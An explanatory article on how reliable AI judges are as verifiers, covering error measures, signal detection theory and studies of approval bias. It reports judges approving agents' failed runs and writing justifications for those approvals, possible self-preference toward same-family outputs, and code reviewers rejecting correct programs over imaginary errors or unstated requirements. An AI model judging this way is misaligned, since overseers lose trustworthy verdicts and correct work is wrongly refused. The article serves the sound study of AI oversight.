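# How reliable AI judges are as verifiers, and why they approve too much

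## What an AI verifier does and how its errors are counted

An AI verifier, also called a judge or grader, is a model that checks a piece of work, usually another AI model's output, and returns a verdict on whether it is correct or acceptable. Most verifiers are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes their spread to the limits of two older methods. Human graders can assess open-ended answers, but they are slow and expensive and often disagree with one another. Automatic metrics, which score an output by a fixed formula, are cheap and repeatable but only work on tasks with a formal target. A language model can quickly apply written grading instructions to almost any text.

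Much of the demand for AI verifiers comes from benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare models. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues had models mark answers to 400 trivia questions with a single word, "correct" or "incorrect". Verifiers are also used inside agents, systems in which a model works through a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. The AI company Anthropic describes a feature in *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) in which the developer writes a rubric, or list of criteria, and a separate grader checks the agent's output against it without access to the agent's reasoning. According to the feature's documentation, *Define outcomes*, a result of "satisfied" ends the work, while "needs_revision" sends the agent back for another try.

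A verifier's verdict can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The verifier's mistakes then directly affect what the model learns.

A verifier can fail good work or pass bad work, and many that researchers have measured pass bad work far too often. This problem can be completely invisible in overall accuracy, the most familiar measure of a verifier's quality.

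### What goes in and what comes out

In its simplest form, a verifier is a function: verdict = judge(output, context). The context may include the task, a rubric, a reference answer (a known correct answer for comparison), worked examples, or a record of the steps an agent took. The verdict may be a pass or fail, a score, a preference between candidates, or a written critique. The verifier can base its verdict only on the output, the context, and what the model learned in training.

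*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example of how much a judge's verdict can depend on what it sees. Someone wanted to know what it typically costs to build an extra storey onto a house. The system looked up three passages but replied that they did not settle the question, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs, but flagged the error once it could also see the passages. Across three judges whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold, what the judge saw mattered more than which judge was used.

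Agents make the problem worse because the evidence may not be in any text. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent, which can end its transcript by saying it has booked the flight, though success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Some verifiers therefore use tools to reopen files, run code or query the database before they decide. You et al. call this approach "agent-as-a-judge". They compared five such judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains, but those benchmarks mostly test preferences between answers, so a judge has little reason to look for evidence.

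A reference answer changes the job. Without one, the verifier more or less has to solve the problem itself; with one, it only has to decide whether two answers match. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, measured the difference on 2,000 answers to reasoning problems, half of them correct. When they removed the reference, eleven of twelve models lost between 6 and 19 percentage points of accuracy. Qwen3-32B, the best of the twelve, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. (The twelfth model scored below a coin toss either way.)

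References can also introduce errors. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that compared 624 answers only with references made 5 errors by being too lenient and 66 by being too strict, mostly because the list of accepted answers was incomplete. Verifiers also don't always follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that grading became much less reliable when the reference was swapped for a wrong answer, because the models relied on their existing knowledge instead. A reference may not help when many different outputs would be acceptable. On news summaries, Kumar and colleagues found that a judge with a correct reference summary did no better than a judge without one.

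The verifier described so far looks at one output at a time, which researchers call pointwise judging. The main alternative in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is pairwise comparison, where the judge reads two responses and picks the better one. Pairwise judging suits collecting preferences, as *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes, but grading against a standard needs an absolute judgment. The winner of a pairwise comparison may still be wrong, because the loser may be worse, so questions about false approval concern pointwise verdicts.

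A developer can turn an AI judge's score into a pass or fail by choosing a cut-off. Rubric-based judging, which *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as increasingly common, breaks one overall judgment into a yes or no for each criterion. Each of these answers can be right or wrong in the same ways as an overall verdict.

### Rules, tests and model verdicts

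In mathematics, developers often check answers without a model, using a program with hand-written rules that compares the final answer with the reference. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular programs of this kind and found that more than 99% of the answers they passed were correct, but that the programs rejected about 14% of correct answers on average. Such programs can miss that two answers are equivalent. For example, "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same length of time but different strings of characters, and a program can match 0.5π to 90° only if it takes into account that the question is about angles.

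A model can recognise these equivalences, but its flexibility also lets errors through. In *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), one strict program rejected the correct answer f(x) = 2x because it was inside a formatting command. OpenAI's o3 model accepted that answer, but it also gave credit for a set of solutions that was only partly right.

For code, the usual fixed check is a software test, which runs the program and compares its behaviour with what the test's author expected. Tests provide evidence that reading the code cannot fully replace, but they can also fail valid work. Anthropic's guide mentions tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents, that required a script but didn't specify its location, while the tests checked only one place, so an agent could meet every stated requirement and still fail.

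### The four outcomes

To measure a verifier, testers compare its verdicts with a ground truth, the verdict they take as right, which usually comes from human experts or an exact check. With a correct output as the "positive", each case falls into one of four groups:

- a true positive is a correct output that the verifier approves;
- a false negative, or false rejection, is a correct output that it rejects;
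- a false positive, or false approval, is a wrong output that it approves;
- a true negative is a wrong output that it rejects.

These four counts form a table called the confusion matrix, and two rates summarise it. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that the verifier approves. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. In medical statistics, these rates are called sensitivity and specificity. Some studies, especially those on safety, count a detected violation as the positive, which swaps the two rates.

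Because each rate looks at only one class of output, neither depends directly on how many outputs were correct to begin with. That share is the base rate. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the ground truth, mixes all three:

accuracy = TPR × base rate + TNR × (1 − base rate)

When most outputs are correct, the TPR dominates this sum and the TNR barely registers.

### A thousand outputs

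Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 925 are correct and 75 wrong. A verifier with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% checks them all. These rates are close to what Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found for models checking feedback on student programs. Rounded to whole outputs, the results are:

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 888 | 37 | 925 |
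| Wrong outputs | 56 | 19 | 75 |
| Total | 944 | 56 | 1,000 |

The verifier gets 888 + 19 = 907 verdicts right, an accuracy of about 91%. This is lower than the 92.5% accuracy of a verifier that approves everything without reading it, which would get 925 verdicts right.

The real verifier lowers the share of wrong outputs from 7.5% before checking to about 6% among those it approves (56 of 944). Its rejections are less reliable than its approvals. Of the 56 outputs it rejects, 37 are correct, so about two thirds of its rejections are mistaken.

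The total score doesn't reveal these errors because false approvals and false rejections partly cancel. The verifier's pass rate is 94.4%, only about two points above the true rate of 92.5%. Errors cancel less when they are mostly of one kind. Thakur and colleagues found judges that agreed with humans in a high percentage of cases but still produced benchmark scores that were 10 to 20 points off. This is one reason they recommend a measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

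A verifier's accuracy also depends on the base rate, the share of outputs that are correct. If only half the outputs in a batch are correct, this same verifier's accuracy drops to 60.5%, and 44% of what it approves is wrong. It still beats approving everything, which scores 50%. Rejecting outputs raises accuracy only if the verifier catches more wrong outputs than it discards correct ones. At a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, that requires a base rate below about 86%. Once the models under test improve past that point, approving everything scores higher than using the verifier, even though it catches no wrong outputs.

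### Youden's index

A better single number takes the two rates and leaves out the base rate:

J = TPR + TNR − 1

This is Youden's index, J, which Youden (1950) proposed in *Index for rating diagnostic tests* as an objective way to rate medical tests, since none separates the sick from the healthy without error. J runs from −1 to 1, and a perfect verifier scores 1. A verifier that approves at random, passing a share p of outputs whether they are right or wrong, has a TPR of p and a TNR of 1 − p, so its J is 0 for any p. This includes a verifier that approves everything, where p is 1. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this case to show that a raw score can be uninformative, since a judge that approves everything reports 100% whatever the true accuracy.

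The verifier in the example has a J of 0.96 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.21, which means it has some ability to tell right from wrong, but not much. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that J is the factor by which a verifier shrinks real differences in pass rate between systems. If one system's true pass rate is ten points higher than another's, a verifier with a J of 0.21 will show a gap of about two points, assuming it makes errors at the same rates on both systems. The paper recommends reporting balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, which carries the same information as J on a more familiar scale.

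J and accuracy can rank verifiers in opposite orders. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a model grader with human raters on answers to legal questions. The grader correctly approved 61.2% of all the answers, correctly rejected 27.1%, wrongly rejected 10.8% and wrongly approved 0.9%. Its accuracy of 88.3% is lower than the 91% in the worked example, but its TPR is 85% and its TNR about 97%, for a J of 0.82, and it is clearly the more useful verifier. Collot and colleagues report a similar reversal between two real judges on a set with 8.3% violations. The judge with the higher accuracy (90% against 85%) caught fewer of the violations (57% against 76%). Approving everything would have given an accuracy of 91.7%, higher than either judge's.

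So accuracy alone cannot show whether a verifier works. J can show whether its verdicts track correctness, but not whether it approves or rejects too much. A verifier with a TPR of 25% and a TNR of 96% also has a J of 0.21, but its failure is the opposite of the one in the example. It would reject three quarters of correct work and approve only 4% of incorrect work. Distinguishing the two verifiers requires looking at TPR and TNR separately.

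## What approval bias is: a low threshold or an inability to see errors

A verifier that rejects only 25% of wrong outputs may have detected signs of error in many of the others and approved them anyway, or it may have missed the errors because they were too subtle for it. The TNR is 25% in both cases, but *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) recommends recalibration when the verifier's threshold is in the wrong place and a more capable model when the verifier cannot see errors.

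The same question arises with factory quality inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) says that this usually happens because inspectors become less willing to call an item faulty, and that remedies for this would fail if inspectors were instead losing their ability to see faults.

The terms researchers use for over-approval mostly describe a pattern of verdicts, not its cause. Jain and colleagues define "agreeableness" as a high TPR combined with a low TNR. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines "agreement bias" as a tendency to over-validate what an agent did. A stricter definition would have to distinguish a low threshold for approval from an inability to see errors.

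### Evidence and a threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, separates a verifier's threshold for approval from its ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones, called discrimination. It assumes that each output gives the verifier some evidence of correctness, and that the verifier approves when this evidence exceeds its threshold. Correct outputs give more evidence on average, but some of them look wrong and some wrong outputs look correct, so the two distributions of evidence overlap. Discrimination is the distance between their averages. Lowering the threshold makes the verifier reject fewer correct outputs and approve more wrong ones, but doesn't change that distance.

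In a batch with as many wrong outputs as correct ones, the neutral threshold is the level of evidence at which an output is equally likely to be wrong or correct. A verifier has approval bias if its own threshold is consistently lower, so that it approves outputs that, given the evidence it has, are more likely wrong than correct.

Two formulas estimate discrimination and the threshold from a verifier's error rates. They use the false positive rate, FPR = 1 − TNR, which is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier approves:

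d' = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −(z(TPR) + z(FPR)) / 2

The function z, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a share into a number of standard deviations: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d' of 0 means that the verifier cannot tell correct outputs from wrong ones at all. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the neutral point. A negative c means a lean towards approval, and it occurs whenever the TPR is higher than the TNR. (In studies that count a flagged error as the positive, c has the opposite sign.)

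### Two verifiers with the same d'

The typical judge in Jain and colleagues' study had about the same rates as the verifier in the thousand-output example. Gemini 2.5 Pro looked much better at catching errors, with the highest TNR of the fourteen models, but it also had the lowest TPR.

| | Typical judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 96% | 83.8% |
| TNR | 25% | 53.5% |
| z(TPR) | 1.75 | 0.99 |
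| z(FPR) | 0.67 | −0.09 |
| d' | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| c | −1.21 | −0.45 |
| J | 0.21 | 0.37 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected twice as many wrong outputs as the typical judge, but its d' is no higher, so it was stricter but hardly better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. If the typical judge's threshold were raised until it rejected 53.5% of wrong outputs, the theory predicts that its TPR would fall to about 84%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Both lean towards approval. At the neutral threshold, each would have a TPR and a TNR of about 70%.

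Youden's index, J, gives a different impression because it nearly doubles from one judge to the other. Under signal detection theory, J peaks at the neutral threshold and falls towards zero as a verifier approves or rejects almost everything. So J measures how informative the verdicts are at the current threshold, while d' measures how well the verifier separates right from wrong at any threshold. Accuracy can mislead in the same way. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 80% to 70% across five models as their thresholds moved towards rejection, with no drop in d'.

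This reading depends on evidence coming in degrees. Thakur and colleagues used a simpler model, in which a judge gives the right verdict with some probability and otherwise says "correct" at a fixed rate, which they call its leniency bias. In that model the first probability is exactly J, so Gemini 2.5 Pro would be the more discerning judge. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) argues that every accuracy measure implies some theory of this kind, and that for human memory the evidence comes in degrees. The same is plausible for language models. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) studied a judge that answers "Yes" or "No" by comparing the probabilities the model gives the two words, and those probabilities vary by degree.

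The formulas also assume that both distributions of evidence are normal and have the same standard deviation. This can be tested with graded scores but not, as Stanislaw and Todorov point out, with pass or fail verdicts. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that the standard deviations are equal. It studied how confident three small models were in their own answers and found that the evidence varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones, with a ratio of standard deviations (wrong over correct) of roughly 0.5 to 0.8.

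Nobody should assume that judges of other models' work show the same ratio, but it would matter if they did. For unequal spreads, the usual replacement for d' is

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(TPR) − s × z(FPR))

where s is that ratio. With s at 0.6, the typical judge gets 1.63 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 1.26, so the stricter judge would actually be the worse discriminator. With s well above 1, the order reverses. The two judges are equally discerning only if the spreads are about equal.

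It can also be hard to say what counts as an inability. Andrade and colleagues found that models checking the work of computer-using agents could describe what success would look like, but still passed records that didn't fit the description. Having the model write out its expectations before it saw the whole record raised failure detection by up to 25 percentage points and accuracy by up to 14. The models may have started using knowledge they had ignored, which would be a gain in discrimination, but a stricter threshold alone can also raise both figures. For example, moving the typical judge described above to the neutral point would add 45 points to its TNR and raise its accuracy on an evenly split batch from 60.5% to about 70%, with no change in d'.

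### Four measures of leniency

Few papers on AI judges report c. Most describe leniency with a simpler number, usually one of these:

- the false approval rate, which is the FPR under another name;
- the approval gap, or the verifier's approval rate minus the human approval rate on the same outputs, which Ahmad and colleagues report as bias;
- the share of the verifier's errors that are false approvals, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, call leniency;
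- the mean score excess, or the average amount by which the verifier's scores exceed the true ones, which Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, uses.

These can give four different answers about which verifier is the most lenient. Suppose four verifiers each score the same 200 outputs, 150 correct and 50 wrong, from 0 to 10 with a fixed pass mark.

| Verifier | False approvals | False rejections | False approval rate | Approval gap (points) | Share of errors that are false approvals | Mean score excess | d' | c |
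|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 22 | 60% | +4.0 | 58% | +0.1 | 0.80 | −0.65 |
| B | 20 | 9 | 40% | +5.5 | 69% | +0.3 | 1.81 | −0.65 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 12% | +2.5 | 86% | +0.2 | 3.65 | −0.65 |
| D | 4 | 12 | 8% | −4.0 | 25% | +1.0 | 2.81 | 0.00 |

Judge A is the most lenient by false approval rate, B by approval gap, C by share of errors and D by score excess. But A, B and C have the same threshold and differ only in discrimination. Three of the four measures make that look like a difference in leniency. D's verdicts don't lean either way. It inflates the scores of answers that are far enough from the pass mark that the extra points don't change the result.

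A similar case occurred in one condition of a study by Ahmad and colleagues, where the judge approved 58% of 200 answers and the human consensus approved 56.5%. The judge wrongly approved 33 of the 87 answers that the humans rejected, a false approval rate of about 38%. But it also wrongly rejected 30 answers, so the overall approval rates differed by only 1.5 points.

Zhu's judge was more like verifier C. It checked short answers against ten-item checklists and, on average, credited each answer with 0.46 more items than it contained. It accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. About 84 of its 85 errors were false approvals, so it was almost as lenient as possible by the share-of-errors measure, even though it was right on more than 95% of items. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's figures need the same caution, because their judges were 96.5% accurate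 on average over 600 answers, which leaves only about 21 errors per judge from which to calculate a share.

Score averages can hide errors too. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), Grok 4.3 scored answers only about 2 percentage points higher than the human experts did on average, the smallest excess among the four lenient judges. But it was the least accurate of the five judges on individual answers, typically off by 13 points, because it scored some far too high and others far too low.

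The approval gap and the share of errors that are false approvals have another problem, which is that both change with the base rate. At a base rate of 92.5%, the typical judge from the previous table has an approval gap of about 2 points, and 60% of its errors are false approvals. On an evenly split batch, the same judge with the same threshold has a gap of 35.5 points, and 95% of its errors are false approvals. *OSReward* (2026), a test of models that judge computer-using agents, reports three false approvals for every false rejection across its judges. A verifier that wrongly judged 10% of successes and 10% of failures would produce the same ratio if there were three times as many failures as successes. Another chart in *OSReward* avoids this problem by plotting each judge's accuracy on successes against its accuracy on failures.

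If a paper gives the TPR, the TNR and the base rate, readers can calculate everything in the table except the score excess. Of the measures in the table, c is closest to the definition of approval bias, as long as its assumptions roughly hold.

### Biases that look similar

Several other biases lead verifiers to pass wrong outputs. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a stated view, is the easiest to confuse with approval bias. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges of agents' work by adding a remark that contradicted the judge's original verdict. On four of five datasets, negative remarks misled the judges more than positive ones. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a negative remark overturned 28% of correct approvals, while a positive one overturned 5% of correct rejections. A sycophantic judge can therefore err in either direction, depending on the remark, whereas approval bias makes a judge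 approve too much even without a remark.

Self-preference is a model's leniency towards its own outputs, and a tester can look for it by having the model judge outputs from different sources. When all the outputs come from one source, self-preference is hard to separate from approval bias. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that at least 96.6% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were false approvals in every set-up, but all the answers it judged came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, another Google model. They suggest that something close to self-preference may be involved. Testing the judge on answers from other developers' models would help to settle this.

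*Bias in the Loop* (2026) groups preferences for position and length with other cases in which an irrelevant cue changes the verdict. Position matters most when a judge compares two answers. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), even one of the stronger judges changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. A position preference cannot raise the number of approvals in these comparisons, because one answer wins either way. A preference for length can lead a judge to approve long wrong answers and reject short correct ones. If length is unrelated to correctness in a batch, this preference mostly makes correct and wrong answers harder to tell apart, which lowers d'.

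Sometimes a judge approves too much because its rubric is too lenient. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), four safety judges received a more lenient version of their rubric. Between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts changed, and at least 99% of those changes were from "unsafe" to "safe". The judges were following the rubric. If humans applying the same rubric also approve the bad outputs, the rubric needs rewriting, and a different judge or threshold won't help.

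### Two hard cases

A verifier that approves everything has the most extreme approval bias, because its threshold is below any possible evidence. Yet in the earlier batch, where 925 of 1,000 outputs are correct, it would be 92.5% accurate. A verifier with the typical judge's d' of 1.08 could reach at most 92.6% at this base rate, and only with its threshold at a c of about −2.3, which is even more lenient than the judge's actual −1.21.

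Approval bias is therefore not always a mistake. Whether it is one depends on the base rate and on how much harm each kind of error does. In this batch, the neutral threshold would be the best choice only if a false approval did about twelve times as much harm as a false rejection. *You shall not pass*, an experiment on spotting fake IDs, found that people adjust in a similar way. Participants were more willing to accept an ID when fakes were rare, with no detectable change in d'. A shift towards leniency can even be an improvement, as *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) found for verifiers that had been flagging too many correct solutions.

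A verifier that approves everything gets a perfect score if testers show it only correct outputs, so they can't learn from that score whether it can spot errors. Wixted makes the same point about a person with amnesia who answers "yes" to every face in a memory test. Adding wrong outputs fixes this, but d' then can't be calculated for such a verifier because z(100%) is infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) handles extreme rates with the standard log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. With 925 correct and 75 wrong outputs, this correction gives a verifier that approves everything a d' of about 0.8, purely because the two groups differ in size, whereas J is correctly 0.

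The other hard case is a verifier that approves wrong outputs only when it can't detect their errors. Suppose it detects the errors in 40% of wrong outputs and always rejects those outputs. It can't distinguish the other 60% from correct outputs, and it rejects 4% of each. Its TPR is 96% and its TNR is about 42%. The formula gives a c of −0.97, which suggests a strong lean towards approval.

By the definition above, however, this verifier has no approval bias. In an evenly split batch, 62.5% of the outputs that look correct to it are correct, so its evidence supports approving them. The formula fails here because the evidence from wrong outputs forms two separate groups instead of a single bell curve. Making the verifier stricter would make it worse, because it would reject hidden errors and correct outputs at the same rate. By the time its TPR and TNR were equal, it would be rejecting 37.5%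 of correct outputs, and J would have fallen from 0.38 to 0.25. The judge in the house-extension example was in a similar position until it could see the retrieved passages, because changing its threshold could not have given it the evidence it lacked.

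## How often verifiers approve wrong outputs, and when they reject right ones

The error rates for the lenient verifier in the earlier examples come from a single study of a fairly unusual task, and the models in that study are now old. Researchers have found similar leniency in models that check web agents and mathematical solutions, but they have also found AI code reviewers that reject more than half of the correct programs they read. Whether AI verifiers approve too much depends on the task, the model and the model's age.

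### Feedback on student programs

Jain and colleagues used 366 faulty Python programs that students had submitted for 69 high-school assignments. Fourteen models each wrote feedback on every program and then judged all the feedback. Each judge received the assignment, the student's program, a corrected version and the test results, but no reference feedback. It had to list the student's mistakes before marking each comment as valid or invalid.

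Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the fourteen models, about 6,000 comments, and found 453 invalid. About four fifths of the invalid comments gave wrong advice, and the rest referred to code the student hadn't written. Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

The judges also tended to miss the same errors. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were approved by all fourteen judges (the paper gives both 26% and 29%), while only 2% were rejected by all of them. A low threshold for approval doesn't explain the shared misses well, because even Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the strictest judge, approved these comments. More likely, none of the models could detect the errors.

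The largest error any one judge made in scoring the six models was an underestimate. The judge estimated that 75.2% of Qwen Coder Plus's comments were valid, while human experts had found that 92.8% were.

Jain and colleagues also developed voting and regression methods to correct such scores. But they studied only this one task, and their newest judges, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025.

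### Agents that did not finish the job

To check an agent's work, a verifier reads a long record of screenshots and actions and decides whether the result is what the user wanted. Andrade and colleagues had models from more than 13 families do this on about 1,300 tasks in a web browser, on a desktop computer and with a simulated robot. One task was to add the cheapest opaque phone case to a shopping cart. The ground truth came from the benchmarks' own scripts, which can check the state of the website or computer directly. Some of the web scripts were wrong, so the researchers corrected them and compared the new versions with human labels.

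Some verifiers caught only half of the failed runs. The problem affected even a verifier that recognised more than 90% of the successful ones, and it persisted across more than 28 ways of wording the instructions and scoring the result. Neither longer reasoning nor a majority vote over repeated verdicts removed it. Verifiers often wrote justifications for their mistaken approvals. Self-preference can't be the whole explanation, because the bias towards approval also appeared when the agent and the verifier ran on different models.

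Testing such a verifier on a weak agent can make it look better than it is, because weak agents often fail in obvious ways, such as repeating one action over and over or ending on an error page. Andrade and colleagues therefore built a stronger web agent that succeeded and failed about equally often. They found that the bias grew as the agent became more capable relative to the verifier.

In their two-step remedy, the model first describes what a successful run would look like. At this stage it sees only the task and a little of the record, such as the opening screenshot, so the agent's later behaviour can't influence the description. It then reads the whole record alongside the description and gives a verdict.

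Besides catching more failures, the method helped agents that received its feedback while they worked, raising completion rates by 9 percentage points for a web agent, 5 for a desktop agent and 8 for the robot. A stricter threshold alone might explain these gains too, because an agent that reconsiders more often may succeed more often even if some objections are mistaken.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports an even lower detection rate in a deployed product, an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The paper compares the agent's automatic quality check with a full human review of the conversations. In one batch, the check caught two of the nine recurring problems that reviewers found. In another, it passed all 100 conversations, although reviewers confirmed 23 defects. If each defect counts as a wrong output, the check's TNR in that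 batch was zero (95% confidence interval 0% to 14%).

In a set of 220 conversations, the model behind the check wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the contents of the cart or with the step where the customer confirms the order. Because the model could only score intent, brand voice and personalisation, it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The check ignored these scores, so none of the notes could fail a conversation. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded rule.

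A rubric can miss serious errors too. In one conversation, a customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned having just realised they were allergic to dairy, and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. The rubric had no categories for safety, keeping track of the order, or recovering from mistakes. Half of the 30 recurring problems the reviewers found fell into gaps like these.

The study is therefore weak evidence that models lean towards approval. The false approvals came from the system around the model, and a stricter model would not have prevented them. The 125 notes also don't show how accurate the model was, since some may have been false alarms.

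### Why errors get harder to catch as generators improve

A verifier's TNR also depends on which model made the errors. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 models both as generators, which solve problems, and as verifiers. The test set had 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 in general knowledge and 901 in natural-language reasoning. Each verifier was given a problem and a solution, but no reference answer, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

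As the generators got stronger, verifiers rejected a far smaller share of their wrong solutions. In mathematics, for example, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The share of correct solutions that verifiers approved rose only slightly. Zhou and colleagues measured the rejection rate for wrong solutions only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so the stronger models' errors didn't simply come from harder problems.

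The reason seems to be the kind of errors that strong models make. A weak model may contradict itself, make basic arithmetic mistakes or never give a final answer, and a verifier can notice any of these without solving the problem. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from there, so its solution is consistent but wrong. When another model, GPT-4.1-mini, searched nearly 99,000 wrong solutions for superficial errors, it found fewer in those from stronger generators. This evidence also comes from an AI judge, although spotting a contradiction is easier than verifying a solution.

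The drop in TNR means checking helps less as generators improve. Suppose the weaker generator solves 50% of problems, the stronger one solves 80%, and the verifier approves 95% of correct solutions from both. With the TNRs above, keeping only the approved solutions lowers the share that are wrong from 50% to about 25% for the weaker generator, but only from 20% to about 18% for the stronger one.

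GPT-4o usually verified solutions better than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, but its advantage shrank when strong generators wrote the solutions. Two verifiers trained to reason at length before answering also rejected fewer wrong solutions as the generators improved. All of these models are now old, so the study can't show how well a current verifier would judge a current generator's solutions.

Zhou and colleagues divided the problems into four groups by how often the 15 models solved them. Verifiers approved more of the correct solutions on easier problems. The share of wrong solutions they rejected (TNR) showed no clear trend, except that the two long-reasoning verifiers also rejected more of the wrong solutions on easier problems.

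Verifiers often solve a problem themselves and then compare answers. On hard problems, their own answer is more likely to be wrong, and they can then reject a correct solution because it doesn't match. GPT-4o had made an error in its own solution in 39.1% of its false rejections on hard problems, which leaves most of them unexplained.

The same habit can make a verifier less accurate than random guessing. If a multiple-choice question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, it rejects every correct answer, because none matches its own. It approves the wrong answers that match its choice, which would be about half of them. Its TPR is then 0% and its TNR about 50%, for a balanced accuracy of about 25%. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracies below 50% on their hardest reasoning problems. A model can therefore approve too many of a strong generator's errors and also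 reject too many correct solutions to hard problems.

### Verifiers that fail correct work

In code review, false rejections can be much more common than false approvals. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, paired each of more than 700 programming tasks with a correct program and a faulty one. Five models judged one program at a time against the task description, without being able to run the code. One version of the prompt required only a yes or no, another also required an explanation, and the fullest required the model to explain any rejection and fix the code.

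With the yes-or-no prompt, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, and 35.9% on a similar set called MBPP. It approved only 2.4% of the faulty programs on HumanEval and 3.7% on MBPP. With the fullest prompt, it rejected 73.2% of the correct programs on HumanEval and 87.9% on MBPP, where its false rejections rose from 184 to 451. Adding only a request for an explanation to the yes-or-no prompt was enough to cut its false approvals on MBPP from 19 to zero.

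Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most recent of the five models, followed the same pattern less dramatically. On HumanEval, its false rejections rose from 26.2% with the simplest prompt to 36.0% with the fullest, while its false approvals fell from 2.4% to 0.6%. The formulas from signal detection theory give a d' of 2.6 with the simplest prompt and 2.9 with the fullest, and the criterion, c, goes from 0.7 to 1.1. So the longer prompt mainly made the model stricter. (The second d' is rough, because a 0.6% false approval rate corresponds to a single program.)

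There were exceptions to this pattern. Mistral Small 3.1 became more lenient on HumanEval when it had to explain its verdicts, with false approvals rising from 6.7% to 14.6%. When the same model answered only yes or no on QuixBugs, a small set of classic algorithms with known bugs, it approved 40% of the faulty programs and rejected 40% of the correct ones. It favored neither approval nor rejection on QuixBugs, and its errors came from the difficulty of the task.

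Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 false rejections. In 48.2% of cases, the reason was a supposed error in the program's logic, often without an example of an input that would fail. In another 14.1%, it was a requirement that wasn't in the description. Most of the remaining reasons were imaginary errors at boundary values and misreadings of the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

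Some of these rejections may have been reasonable, because a short description can allow more than one behaviour while the benchmark accepts a particular solution as correct. But this can't account for most of them. Jin and Chen built a filter that ran both the original program and the model's proposed fix on a set of tests, and overturned the rejection if, for example, both passed with the same results. On HumanEval, the filter cut the average false rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3%. It also let through a few more faulty programs, raising GPT-4o's false approval rate from zero to 1.8%.

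Over-rejection also happens outside code. Judged against human raters, the model grader of legal answers in *Beyond Case Law* wrongly rejected about twelve times as many answers as it wrongly approved. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, judges working from an incomplete list of accepted answers were also mostly too strict.

### Judges that can see the correct answer

A reference answer makes checking much easier, even for small models. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 open models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters as judges of answers to maths, science and general reasoning questions. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer and a response from one of two other models. The best judge, Phi-4, was right in 89.55% of 64,824 cases, although its replies were limited to ten tokens (a few words). Longer reasoning helped on some tasks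 and hurt on others.

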